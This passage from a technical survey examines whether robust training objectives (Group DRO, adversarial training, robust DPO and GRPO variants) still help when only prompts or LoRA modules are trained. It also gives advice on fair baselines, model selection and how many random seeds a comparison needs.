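In prompt-tuning results, much of the robustness often comes from the encoder. APT's 19.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack includes the 9.5 per cent that TeCoA's encoder achieved with hand-written prompts, so the tuned prompt added 10.1 points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a model that is already fairly robust. Estimates of training compute should also include training that encoder, even if the prompt has only a few thousand parameters.

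Defences that act at test time need particularly careful evaluation. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, COLA corrects the image and text vectors without training. It averages 46.2 per cent robust accuracy at 1/255, far above TeCoA, and 62.0 per cent clean accuracy, above the original CLIP. Fu and Zhang conclude that training-free defences have more potential, but they don't say whether their PGD attack accounted for COLA's correction. If they attacked only the underlying CLIP, the robust accuracy is misleading for the same reason as in a test that ignores a learned prompt.

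Inconsistent results can reveal a failed attack. Accuracy should normally be no higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, but for hand-written prompts on DTD, Zhao and colleagues report 20.5 per cent under AutoAttack and 11.2 under PGD. On EuroSAT, APT scores 29.8 under AutoAttack and 24.5 under PGD. Using the lower score in these two cases reduces the average for hand-written prompts from 9.5 to 8.7 and for APT from 19.6 to 19.1.

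A new method can also look better than it is if the baselines are run with their original settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses revised settings for TeCoA because Schlarmann and colleagues had found that ten PGD steps and a different optimiser worked better than the original ones. *AGFT* (2026) likewise retunes the learning rate of a rival method whose developers had designed it for a smaller dataset.

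An evaluator should ask for:

- the training budget and the test budget, with clean accuracy beside every robust score
- attacks that use gradients through the whole final system, including the learned prompt and any router or correction step
- both long PGD runs and AutoAttack, counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack
- robust accuracy at several budgets, which should fall steadily and approach zero when the budget is very large
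- the starting encoder's score with hand-written prompts, and the score of the same module trained on clean images from the same encoder
- results on classes outside the training data, if the model will have to recognise any

The module trained on clean images is the most important baseline for judging whether the classical method transferred. It is the equivalent of ERM, and the main comparisons by Zhao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both lack it. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of APT's 10.1-point gain came from adversarial training and how much from learning the task.

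## Robust objectives in the post-training of language models

Errors are easy to count when CLIP picks one class from a list, but harder to count when a language model writes free text, because one question can have thousands of acceptable answers. This difference changes both the loss that a robust method optimizes and the groups it is meant to protect.

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, to make a language model better at following instructions and reasoning. The simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of example answers and averages the loss over all of them, so it is ERM applied to text. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones, which are scored by a second model or by a simple check, such as whether the final number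 is right.

The groups may be populations of users, types of task or levels of difficulty. Few datasets come with such labels, so researchers often have to invent them. (Papers on language models call the user's text a prompt, which has nothing to do with prompt tuning.)

### How much a change of users matters

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies how a model performs on requests from people or periods missing from its training data. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They kept the English requests and divided them by date, by type of user (how early people started and how often they wrote) and by region. This gave 192 pairings of training and test data.

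For each pairing, Seegmiller and Preum compared two models that started from the same pretrained network. The "home" model had trained on data from the same source as the test requests, and the "away" model had trained on other data. GPT-4o judged which model answered better. They trained 81 away models with rank-8 LoRA, using 27 training sets and three networks with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The table averages the results over the three networks. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, and it was 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

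| Difference between training and test | Pairings | MAUVE | Home model better (%) | Away model better (%) | Tie (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73 per cent, meaning that the away model lost 73 per cent of the comparisons, not that its quality fell by 73 per cent. The answers could differ only slightly and still produce such a figure.

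For time, the home model won only about 54 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. This probably understates the effect, because the home model's training data came from all months up to the test month, so most of it could be as old as the away model's.

The results for users and regions are surprisingly one-sided. Better training data in some groups can't explain this, because every group served as both home and away, and a generally better model would have won in both roles. The measured shift doesn't explain it either, because the home model's advantage was far larger for types of user than for time periods, even though the types of user differed less by MAUVE.

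Repetition may be part of the explanation, since frequent users often sent the same template with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum removed overlap between training and test requests, but they don't describe keeping all of a user's requests in either the training set or the test set, so a home model could have been trained on near-copies of test requests. Some of the regional difference may also be due to language, since their example of a request from Paris is in French despite the English filter. Comparing two models trained on random samples would be a useful control, but the main results include such a control only for the similarity measures.

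The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model, losing 89 per cent of comparisons across types of user, compared with 88 per cent for the smaller model. LENS does not test any robust method, but it shows that a small LoRA module can adapt closely to the people who supplied its data.

### The standard that ordinary training sets

Spurious correlations are also a problem in post-training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) compares SFT with two preference methods, DPO and KTO. DPO learns from pairs of answers, and KTO from single answers marked as good or bad. The comparison uses synthetic tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with training data that is either 10 or 90 per cent spurious.

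Models often, but not always, did worse with the more spurious data. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT was more robust on complex tasks with a lot of context. Switching from SFT to preference methods is therefore not a general remedy. The comparison was between objectives, so it gives no evidence about small modules.

Robust methods had already shown little advantage over ordinary training on simpler language tasks. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five tasks, including sentiment analysis and toxic text detection. They tested five established robust methods and found no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, although some methods helped in particular cases. Tests on DomainBed had given similar results for images. The newer methods use different losses, so they need to be compared separately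 with non-robust versions of the same training.

### Group weights on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$ and trains a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

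The margin $m$ grows when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the margin. With LoRA, the frozen model can serve as the reference model.

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues combined the DPO loss with Group DRO. Their method, group robust preference optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group. The groups might be people in different countries who disagree about which answer is better. The method updates the group weights as Group DRO usually does, with a correction for group size. In tests on data about global opinions, Ramesh and colleagues reported better results for the worst-off groups than non-robust training gave.

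The DPO loss measures improvement relative to the reference model, so this method can give more weight to a group other than the one the model serves worst. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{ref}$, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Two groups start with the same loss even if the original model ranks 90 per cent of the first group's pairs correctly and only 50 per cent of the second's. If the average margin later reaches 2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, and all pairs are close to their group's average, the losses are about 0.127 and 0.474. The weights then move towards the second group because it has improved less since training began. The final test should therefore measure accuracy in each group as well as the DPO loss.

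### Robust to bad labels or to rare groups

Another variant, Dr.DPO, has "distributionally robust" in its name but pushes the weights in the opposite direction to Group DRO. Wu and colleagues designed it for noisy preference data, where some labels are wrong. Its loss is

$$-\beta' \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-L/\beta'}\right],$$

and its gradient gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-L/\beta'}$. Take two pairs with losses of 0.2 and 1.2 and set $\beta' = 1$. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, so the pair with the higher loss counts less. If the losses are high because the labels are wrong, Dr.DPO has the better approach. If they are high because the examples come from a neglected group, it may neglect that group further.

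In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared both variants with SFT and ordinary DPO on questions about European financial regulation. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 359 pairs of answers, corrupting the rejected answers with wrong laws, wrong articles or invented claims. Three language models judged the answers to 100 new questions. A rule-based score, citation F1, measured how well the cited provisions matched those in the regulator's answer.

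| Training | Judges' score (1–5) | Citation F1 | Citations per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.959 | 0.245 | – |
| SFT | 2.281 | 0.181 | 5.11 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 0.229 | 1.59 |
| Dr.DPO | 2.074 | 0.223 | 1.93 |
| Group robust preference optimisation | 2.056 | 0.229 | 1.79 |

Neither robust method improved on DPO. This is some of the most direct evidence for LoRA, because the starting model, the module and the learning rate were the same throughout. But it is a weak test of robustness. The test questions came from the same two regulators as the training questions, so there was no deliberate shift. Rakhmasari and colleagues also report no worst-group score and don't say in the main text what the groups were. With 359 pairs, batches of 16 and three passes through the data, training lasted only about 67 updates, which may have been too few for the group weights to change much.

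The training data affected citation F1 at least as much as the objective did. When Rakhmasari and colleagues trained with DPO on one kind of error at a time, citation F1 ranged from 0.225 to 0.251, compared with 0.223 to 0.229 across the three preference objectives. With only 100 questions, none of these small differences is reliable.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. The judges rated SFT's answers highest, apparently because they contained many citations, but SFT had the lowest citation F1. A robust objective could look successful for the same reason, so a score from a language model needs an independent check where possible.

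### Protecting against three shifts at once

Reweighting groups assumes that each group stays the same and only its share changes. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a three-level method that also protects against two changes within groups: different wording of the questions and different preferences between the same answers.

For preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could be the wrong way round. Reversing a label changes the loss from $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ to $\ln(1+e^{m})$, which is exactly $m$ higher. The worst case is therefore

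$$\ln(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a finite margin of $\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is between 0 and one half. At $\rho = 0.05$, this margin is about 2.9. Training is therefore less likely to make the model extremely confident about a preference that may be wrong.

For wording, the method searches for small changes to the vectors representing the question that raise the loss most, which is adversarial training applied to text vectors instead of pixels. At the third level, it gives more weight to groups with high losses but limits how far the weights can move from the groups' original shares.

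Jian and Yang built their main test from short social-media texts labelled with emotions. They used a reward model to create preference pairs and clustered the texts into six groups. The shifted tests changed the mix of groups, replaced words with synonyms, changed the reward behind the preferences, or did all three. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and its last column averages the four shifted tests. WDPO, an earlier method, guards against changes in the preference data as a whole, without separating the levels.

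| Training | No shift (%) | Shifted tests (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Group weights only | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Preference protection only | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Wording protection only | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| All three | 85.1 | 81.6 |
| WDPO | 84.1 | 80.3 |

Most of the gain came from changing the question vectors, which alone added 4.1 points over DPO on the shifted tests, while group weights alone added 0.7. Jian and Yang note that the version with only group weights reduces to the method of Ramesh and colleagues. With Llama 3.2-1B, this version and DPO both scored 83.4 per cent on the test that changed the mix of groups, although group weights should handle that shift best.

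The full method also gained more without a shift (7.3 points) than with one (4.7 points). It seems to have improved performance on the worst group in both settings rather than reduced the drop caused by the shift. That is still useful, but a test with only shifted data could not have shown which of these had happened.

Results on standard tests of larger models were mixed. With Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 75.4 with DPO to 79.6 with the best setting, while the score on a broad knowledge test rose only from 36.8 to 37.1. Jian and Yang don't mention LoRA or frozen weights in the main text, so these gains aren't evidence about small modules. All three protections could still be used with LoRA, because the gradient with respect to the question vectors can pass through frozen weights.

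### Robust reward models

DPO skips a step that many systems still use, which is to train a separate reward model $r$ on the preference pairs. The usual loss is

$$L_R = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Group DRO fits this case easily: replace the average of $L_R$ with its value in the worst group. A reward model is a classifier of pairs, so everything about reweighting a frozen image encoder has a direct parallel. One could freeze the language model and train only the layer that produces the score, or add LoRA if the frozen features don't capture what a group cares about.

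However, weights cannot satisfy two groups that give opposite labels to the same pair. If one group prefers short answers and the other prefers long ones, a single reward model without information about the user can at best learn a compromise. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore proposed learning several reward models and then training the language model to maximise the lowest reward among the groups. This resembles training a separate module for each domain, except that the final model serves everyone.

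The studies of preference and reasoning methods in this section don't test robust reward models. Jian and Yang trained a reward model, but with an ordinary loss and only to create data. A fair test would first compare robust and ordinary reward models by their accuracy on each group's pairs, and then train a language model with each. The second step matters because a reward model can be accurate on existing pairs but easy to exploit, and reinforcement learning tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

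### Difficulty levels as groups

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so there is no need for preferences. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation. Its abbreviation, GRPO, is unfortunately also the one that Ramesh and colleagues use for group robust preference optimisation. Here the "group" is a set of answers to one question. The model writes several, and each gets an advantage

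$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $r_j$ is the reward for answer $j$, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the rest.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, added Group DRO to this algorithm, with difficulty levels as the groups. They track how often the model solves each question at least once in eight attempts and sort the questions into bins. A question moves to another bin as the model improves. They tested two ways of using the bins, separately:

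- Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages in a bin by a weight that grows with the bin's recent average loss.
- Rollout-GDRO gives some bins more attempts per question and others fewer, while keeping the average number fixed.

The second method uses a square-root rule: the number of attempts at a question should be proportional to the standard deviation of its training signal. For example, suppose noise is measured by the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves the question. A question that the model solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that it solves 5 per cent of the time has 0.22. With equal numbers of both questions and an average of four attempts per question, the best split is about 5.6 attempts for the first kind and 2.4 for the second, before rounding.

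Panaganti and colleagues trained the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Base on about 14,100 questions and measured the share of test questions that each model solved at least once in eight attempts. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Prompt-GDRO raised this share by a relative average of 10.6 per cent and Rollout-GDRO by 10.1 per cent. The method applies to a model's parameters in general and isn't specific to LoRA, and the gains aren't evidence about small modules.

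These results are also only indirect evidence for worst-group training. Rollout-GDRO put no extra weight on the loss of difficult questions but gained almost as much, so the common cause may be that both methods concentrate training where the model can still learn. The groups also change during training, because a question leaves the hard bin once the model learns to solve it, and only the questions it still fails remain. Group DRO normally aims to protect against every mixture of fixed groups, but that protection doesn't carry over to groups that change.

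There is a further problem in how the method measures loss. Panaganti and colleagues use the negative of the training objective, averaged over a question's answers, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. But the advantages for one question always add up to zero:

$$\sum_j A_j = \frac{1}{s+\epsilon}\sum_j (r_j-\mu) = 0.$$

For the first update on a new set of answers, the objective for each answer is its advantage, so the average is zero whether the question is easy or hard, and only the penalty remains. Later updates on the same answers can give other values, but if the code follows the published definition, the bin with the highest loss may be the one where the model has changed most rather than the hardest one.

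A large weight also can't help with questions that the model never solves. If all the answers to a question are wrong, all the advantages are zero, and multiplying them by ten changes nothing. Rollout-GDRO could still help with these questions, because it adds attempts, which could produce an occasional right answer.

### Weighting parts of an answer

A long solution may contain many routine steps and one mistake. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, therefore apply robust weights to parts of an answer instead of groups of questions. They start from an existing algorithm, RTO, which gives every token a reward based on a model trained with DPO. Their version, DRTO, works as follows:

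1. Cut each answer at tokens that the model gave a probability below 5 per cent. Each part has at least 16 tokens, and an answer has at most eight parts.
2. Average the reinforcement-learning loss within each part.
3. Give more weight to the parts with higher losses, then update the model.

There are two versions of the third step. The KL version gives each part a weight proportional to $e^{\eta L}$, much as Group DRO does with groups. The $\chi^2$ version minimises

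$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{SD}(L),$$

where $\bar L$ and $\mathrm{SD}(L)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses. With the published setting of $\rho = 0.1$, a part whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean counts about 1.3 times as much as usual, and a part one standard deviation below it about 0.7 times.

At the first update in DRTO, a token's loss is minus its advantage, so the parts with the highest losses are those that turned out worse than expected. DRTO therefore emphasizes discouraging bad steps more than encouraging good ones. This may well help with reasoning, but it is a different aim from protecting a rare type of question.

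Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematical examples and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 programming questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | SFT | RTO | DRTO, $\chi^2$ | DRTO, KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 61.4 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 17.4 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
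| GPQA, graduate-level science | 24.8 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 84.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| MBPP, programming | 69.4 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

The gain on GSM8K is substantial, but this was the test closest to the training data. Translating the questions into Spanish is a clearer shift, and the gains over RTO on that test were only 0.8 and 1.6 points. The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 is 22 more problems out of 500 and appeared only with the $\chi^2$ version. Jin and colleagues trained each model once, so chance could account for part of that gain.

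In programming, DRTO seems to have repaired a weakness of RTO rather than improved on the best ordinary training. DRTO beat RTO by at least 8 points on MBPP, but RTO had done much worse than SFT there. Compared with SFT, one version of DRTO scored 0.4 points lower and the other 0.8 points higher. On LiveCodeBench, the KL version gained 2.7 points over RTO but showed no gain over SFT.

In the ablations, cutting answers into parts raised the $\chi^2$ version's score on MATH-500 from 18.6 to 22.4 per cent but hardly changed the KL version's. The token rewards also mattered. Without them, adding the robust weights to PPO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.0 per cent to 14.2 or 15.8. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself and tested on new questions from it, RTO scored 80.2 per cent and the two versions of DRTO scored 79.8 and 80.1. DRTO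 therefore loses almost no accuracy on familiar data, but doesn't improve it either.

DRTO took about 16 per cent longer to train than RTO. The main text doesn't mention LoRA, so it is unclear whether the same weighting would work when only a small module is trained.

### Masking gradients that disagree

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, used LoRA and pursued invariance instead of worst-group performance. They wanted a small model to learn the logic of a problem without depending on its subject. They used GPT-4.5 to extract the logical structure of problems from a bank of 50,000 and rewrite each as problems in mathematics, medicine, law and science. They argue that a change to the model that helps with the logic should reduce its error on all four versions, and that a change that helps on only one is more likely to exploit a superficial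 cue.

Let $g_n$ be the gradient for version $n$ and $\bar g$ the average over the four. For each entry $d$ of the weight matrix, the method computes the variance $V_d$ between versions and reduces the gradient where the variance is high:

$$\tilde g_d = \bar g_d\, e^{-\tau V_d}$$

This method is related to IRM and V-REx, but it compares gradients instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Unlike CORAL's penalty, it can act on any trained module, including a text prompt.

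Cheng, Dai and Sun trained LoRA in the attention layers of LLaMA-2-7B. Their method scored 79.4 per cent on the ARB benchmark, compared with 73.2 for the best rival method and 65.1 for SFT, the ERM baseline. The 14.3-point gain over SFT would be one of the largest from combining a classical idea with a small module. Each pass through the training data took about twice as long.

The published method has several problems that make this gain hard to attribute to the mask. One is that the mask may be too weak. With $\tau = 0.5$, halving a gradient entry requires a variance of about 1.4. If the gradient for one of this model's 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices has a norm of 1 and is spread evenly, each entry is about 0.00024, and the variance is so small that the mask multiplies every entry by almost exactly 1. The mask could work only if the gradients were much larger or rescaled first.

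The method is also said to use the full gradient of the weight matrix, reconstructed from the gradients of the LoRA factors, but the published formula multiplies matrices whose shapes don't match. The natural correction has the same form as the perturbation SAM produces when applied to LoRA's factors, so the mask can't detect disagreements in most directions of the weight matrix.

The method factors the masked gradient into $P$ and $Q$, which it uses as the gradients for $B$ and $A$. But $PQ$ equals $(-P)(-Q)$, so the factorization doesn't determine the direction of the update. Suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, both equal to 1, and the masked gradient is 4, which means their product should fall. Factoring 4 as 2 × 2 lowers both numbers, but factoring it as (−2) × (−2) is equally valid and raises both. The code presumably avoids this, since training would be unlikely to work otherwise,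 but the published steps don't show how.

An ablation gives somewhat better evidence than the headline comparison. Applying the mask directly to the gradients of $A$ and $B$ scored 4.7 points lower than the full method. This suggests the reconstruction matters in practice, although the difference could also come from the unusual way of splitting the gradient. The rewritten problems may explain part of the 14.3 points, since seeing the same logic in four subjects could help a model without any mask. Ordinary SFT with the same LoRA module and all four versions of every problem is the baseline that separates the effect of the mask from that of the rewritten problems.

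## Testing whether a classical method added anything

A robustness method applied through a prompt or LoRA can beat published baselines even if its objective didn't help. The gain may come from a better pretrained model, fewer trained weights, a larger hyperparameter search or lucky random seeds. Isolating the objective's effect requires keeping everything else the same.

### Six scores

For one pretrained model and one test set, the comparison needs at least six scores. Four come from training with ERM and with the robust method, each with full fine-tuning and with the small module. The other two are the zero-shot score and the score of a linear probe. In symbols, with $S$ for a score and $m$ for the trained part of the model, the added gain is

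$$G_m = S_{\text{robust},\,m} - S_{\text{ERM},\,m}.$$

The method transfers if $G_{\text{small}}$ is positive by more than chance would explain. Comparing it with $G_{\text{full}}$ tells how much of the original benefit survived. These figures are invented:

| Trained part | ERM (%) | Robust method (%) | Added gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| LoRA | 75 | 76 | 1 |

The robust method does transfer, but its gain falls from 5 points to 1, perhaps because LoRA already prevents many of the same errors.

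The gain may also appear lost only because the fully fine-tuned ERM baseline was poorly tuned. If a better learning rate raised that baseline from 61 to 65, and the robust method was already well tuned, $G_{\text{full}}$ would be only 1. This is a realistic worry, since published averages for fully fine-tuning the same CLIP model differ by more than 15 points.

The zero-shot and linear-probe scores still matter. If zero-shot CLIP scored 77 here, neither LoRA model would be worth using.

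### Equal tuning budgets

The simplest measure of a tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter settings each method may try. DomainBed gives every algorithm the same budget. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole search, so their error bars include random variation from the search as well as from each training run.

Robust methods usually have at least one more hyperparameter than ERM, such as a penalty weight or SAM's radius. A fair comparison still gives both methods the same number of tuning trials. Trying four learning rates for ERM, and the same four rates with five penalty weights each for the robust method, gives ERM 4 trials and the robust method 20. If both get 20, the robust method has to cover a larger space with the same number of trials, which is a fair consequence of having more to tune.

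Trying the same number of settings for two methods doesn't always take the same amount of computation. SAM needs two gradient computations per step, so trying 20 settings of SAM takes about as much computation as trying 40 of ERM. Matching the methods by number of settings or by computation is defensible if the paper states which it used.

All four trained combinations need their own search, because adding a penalty can change the best learning rate, just as switching to LoRA can.

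### A verdict that changed with the learning rate

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) measured how much the learning rate can matter. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for prompt-safety classification, the task of labelling a user's request to a language model as safe or unsafe. The study used only ordinary training, so it covers the ERM column of the design but not the robust one.

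The main test used an encoder with about 400 million parameters and 29,095 training prompts. Rank-16 LoRA trained 8.1 million parameters, plus a new classification head. Each training regime was run with 15 random seeds and scored by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe prompts.

Before any run, Alderete and colleagues fixed an equivalence margin of 2 points. They would call the regimes equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −2 and 2, and not equivalent if it lay entirely outside that range. An interval that crossed a boundary would be inconclusive. This test is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because the experiment was too small.

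The first test used learning rates from earlier work for both regimes. The repeat test used the best of six rates for each regime, chosen on separate validation data after running each rate with five seeds.

| Learning rates | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Full minus LoRA | 90% interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From earlier work | 82.6 | 84.6 | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
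| Selected by the same search | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

The best rate was a quarter of the original for both regimes. On the validation data, using the original rate instead lowered LoRA's score by over 3 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Most of the apparent 2-point difference between the regimes, which was larger than the lead of DomainBed's best algorithm over ERM, therefore came from this one hyperparameter.

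A second experiment shows how a poorly tuned baseline can inflate the gain from an added method. Alderete and colleagues trained a text-generating model of the same size with LoRA to write a verdict, and then to write a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. Adding the reason raised balanced accuracy from 78.7 to 82.7 per cent. But halving the learning rate of the verdict-only model raised its accuracy to 80.4 per cent, which cut the gain from 4.0 points to 2.3. They didn't retune the model that wrote reasons, so the true gain could be larger than 2.3 points.

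The equivalence result applies to one task, one model size and test prompts similar to the training prompts. At the original learning rates, full fine-tuning had a larger lead on prompts unlike the training prompts. It led by 5.8 points on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts, many of them adversarial. Finding out whether this lead also disappears at the selected rates would require repeating the WildJailbreak test.

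An untrained baseline also compared much better with the trained models on shifted data. A language model with 8 billion parameters, prompted for a verdict, scored 76.8 per cent on the familiar test, below every trained model. On WildJailbreak it scored 77.7 per cent, while the trained models scored between 54.5 and 69.6. It also wrongly flagged only about 3 per cent of harmless prompts that look harmful, against 27 to 66 per cent for the trained models. These results are useful for deciding what to deploy, although the larger model may have seen these datasets in pretraining and isn't a zero-shot version of the network that was trained.

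### Three ways to select a model

After the search, researchers must pick one of the trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for this choice, and they describe three. The last column gives ERM's accuracy on PACS under each rule. These DomainBed results are listed in *SAND-mask* (2021), a paper on gradient masking, and in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* by Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023).

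| Rule | Data used to choose | Assumption | ERM on PACS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | Held-out images from all the training domains | The test domain resembles the training domains | 85.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Each training domain in turn, left out of training | Training and test domains come from the same wider collection | 83.0 |
| Selection on the target | Labelled images from the test domain | Such labels exist | 86.7 |

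The first rule takes little compute but may favour a model that relies on peculiarities of the training domains. The second is closer to the real problem but takes more compute. With sketches as the test domain, PACS has three training domains, so testing 20 settings means training 60 models, each on two domains. The final model then uses the best setting and trains on all three. Researchers disagree about which rule is better.

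The choice of model-selection rule can turn a small gain into a loss. In the PACS results that Hemati and colleagues list, CORAL beats ERM by 0.7 points with training-domain validation but trails it by 0.4 with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. A paper should therefore use the same rule for every method and state which rule it used.

Selecting a model by its score on the target domain uses information that the method isn't supposed to have. It is a weaker form of training on the labelled test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this kind of selection valid benchmarking, though they report its results for comparison. They allow each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each hyperparameter setting, and rule out early stopping based on test scores.

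Even with those limits, selecting on the target can raise scores substantially. In the tables in *SAND-mask*, ERM averages 66.6 per cent over DomainBed's seven datasets with training-domain validation and 68.7 per cent with selection on the target. On Terra Incognita, the scores are 46.1 and 53.0. If a paper used target selection for its own method but copied ERM's training-domain validation score, a method identical to ERM would appear to gain 2.1 points on average.

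Information about the target can leak in other ways. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers may narrow the search range after seeing earlier test results, then follow the official selection rule within that range. Information can also come from a text description of the target. Hemati and colleagues used an image generator to redraw training images in the styles of the other training domains. When they also gave the generator a description of the test domain's style, the average over PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet rose from 66.6 to 68.4 per cent. Using such a description is reasonable if it will be available in practice, but then ERM should be trained with it too, for example on the same generated images.

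Worst-group validation labels raise a similar problem. Choosing the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious attribute of every validation image. With those labels, one can stop training when minority-group accuracy starts to fall, which can improve worst-group accuracy without any robust objective. A method chosen this way still depends on group labels, even if it doesn't train on them. ERM should use the same validation labels and stopping rule.

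Selecting a setting and reporting its score on the same data also favors settings that scored well by luck. Alderete and colleagues first searched five LoRA learning rates on the test set, and calculated that picking the best could add 1.03 points even if all five were equally good. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.99 points, so the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.89, and the highest of five such averages is expected to be about 1.16 standard errors too high. They therefore moved the search to validation data. By the same calculation, the best of 20 equally good settings with one run each would look about 3.7 points better than it is.

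### How many seeds a small gain needs

Training the same model again with another random seed changes the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. The scores then vary even though the method is the same. If the standard deviation between seeds is $s$ and each method has $n$ seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

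For a difference of $d$ points to equal two standard errors, a common rough threshold, each method needs

$$n = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

seeds. The table applies this to a 1-point difference, using standard deviations that Alderete and colleagues report for the encoder with LoRA, and assumes that both methods vary equally.

| What is measured | Standard deviation | Seeds per method |
| --- | --- | --- |
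| Familiar test data, selected learning rate | 0.65 | 4 |
| Familiar test data, original learning rate | 1.99 | 32 |
| WildJailbreak, original learning rate | 2.9 | 68 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, original learning rate | 19.6 | 3,074 |

Tuning the learning rate therefore reduced the number of seeds needed from 32 to 4, as well as making the comparison fairer. The last two rows are more worrying for research on robustness, because scores on shifted data can vary much more than scores on familiar data. Establishing a 10-point difference in the rate of wrongly flagged prompts would take about 31 seeds, and establishing a 1-point difference would be practically impossible.

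These numbers are minimums. If the true difference is exactly two standard errors, an experiment will reach the threshold only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about twice as many seeds. Comparing the two added gains, $G_{\text{small}}$ and $G_{\text{full}}$, also doubles the seeds needed per combination, because the comparison uses four noisy averages instead of two. With a standard deviation of 1.99 throughout, detecting a 1-point change in the gain takes 64 seeds for each of the four combinations. Detecting the hypothetical 4-point drop, from 5 points to 1, takes only 4 seeds per combination by the same threshold.

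Using the same seeds for both methods sometimes helps, because some of the random variation may cancel out. In the prompt-safety study, however, seeds that were good for LoRA tended to be slightly bad for full fine-tuning (correlation −0.36), so pairing the runs made the interval wider.

Many papers use far fewer runs. Alderete and colleagues cite 2021 simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues in which comparisons with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

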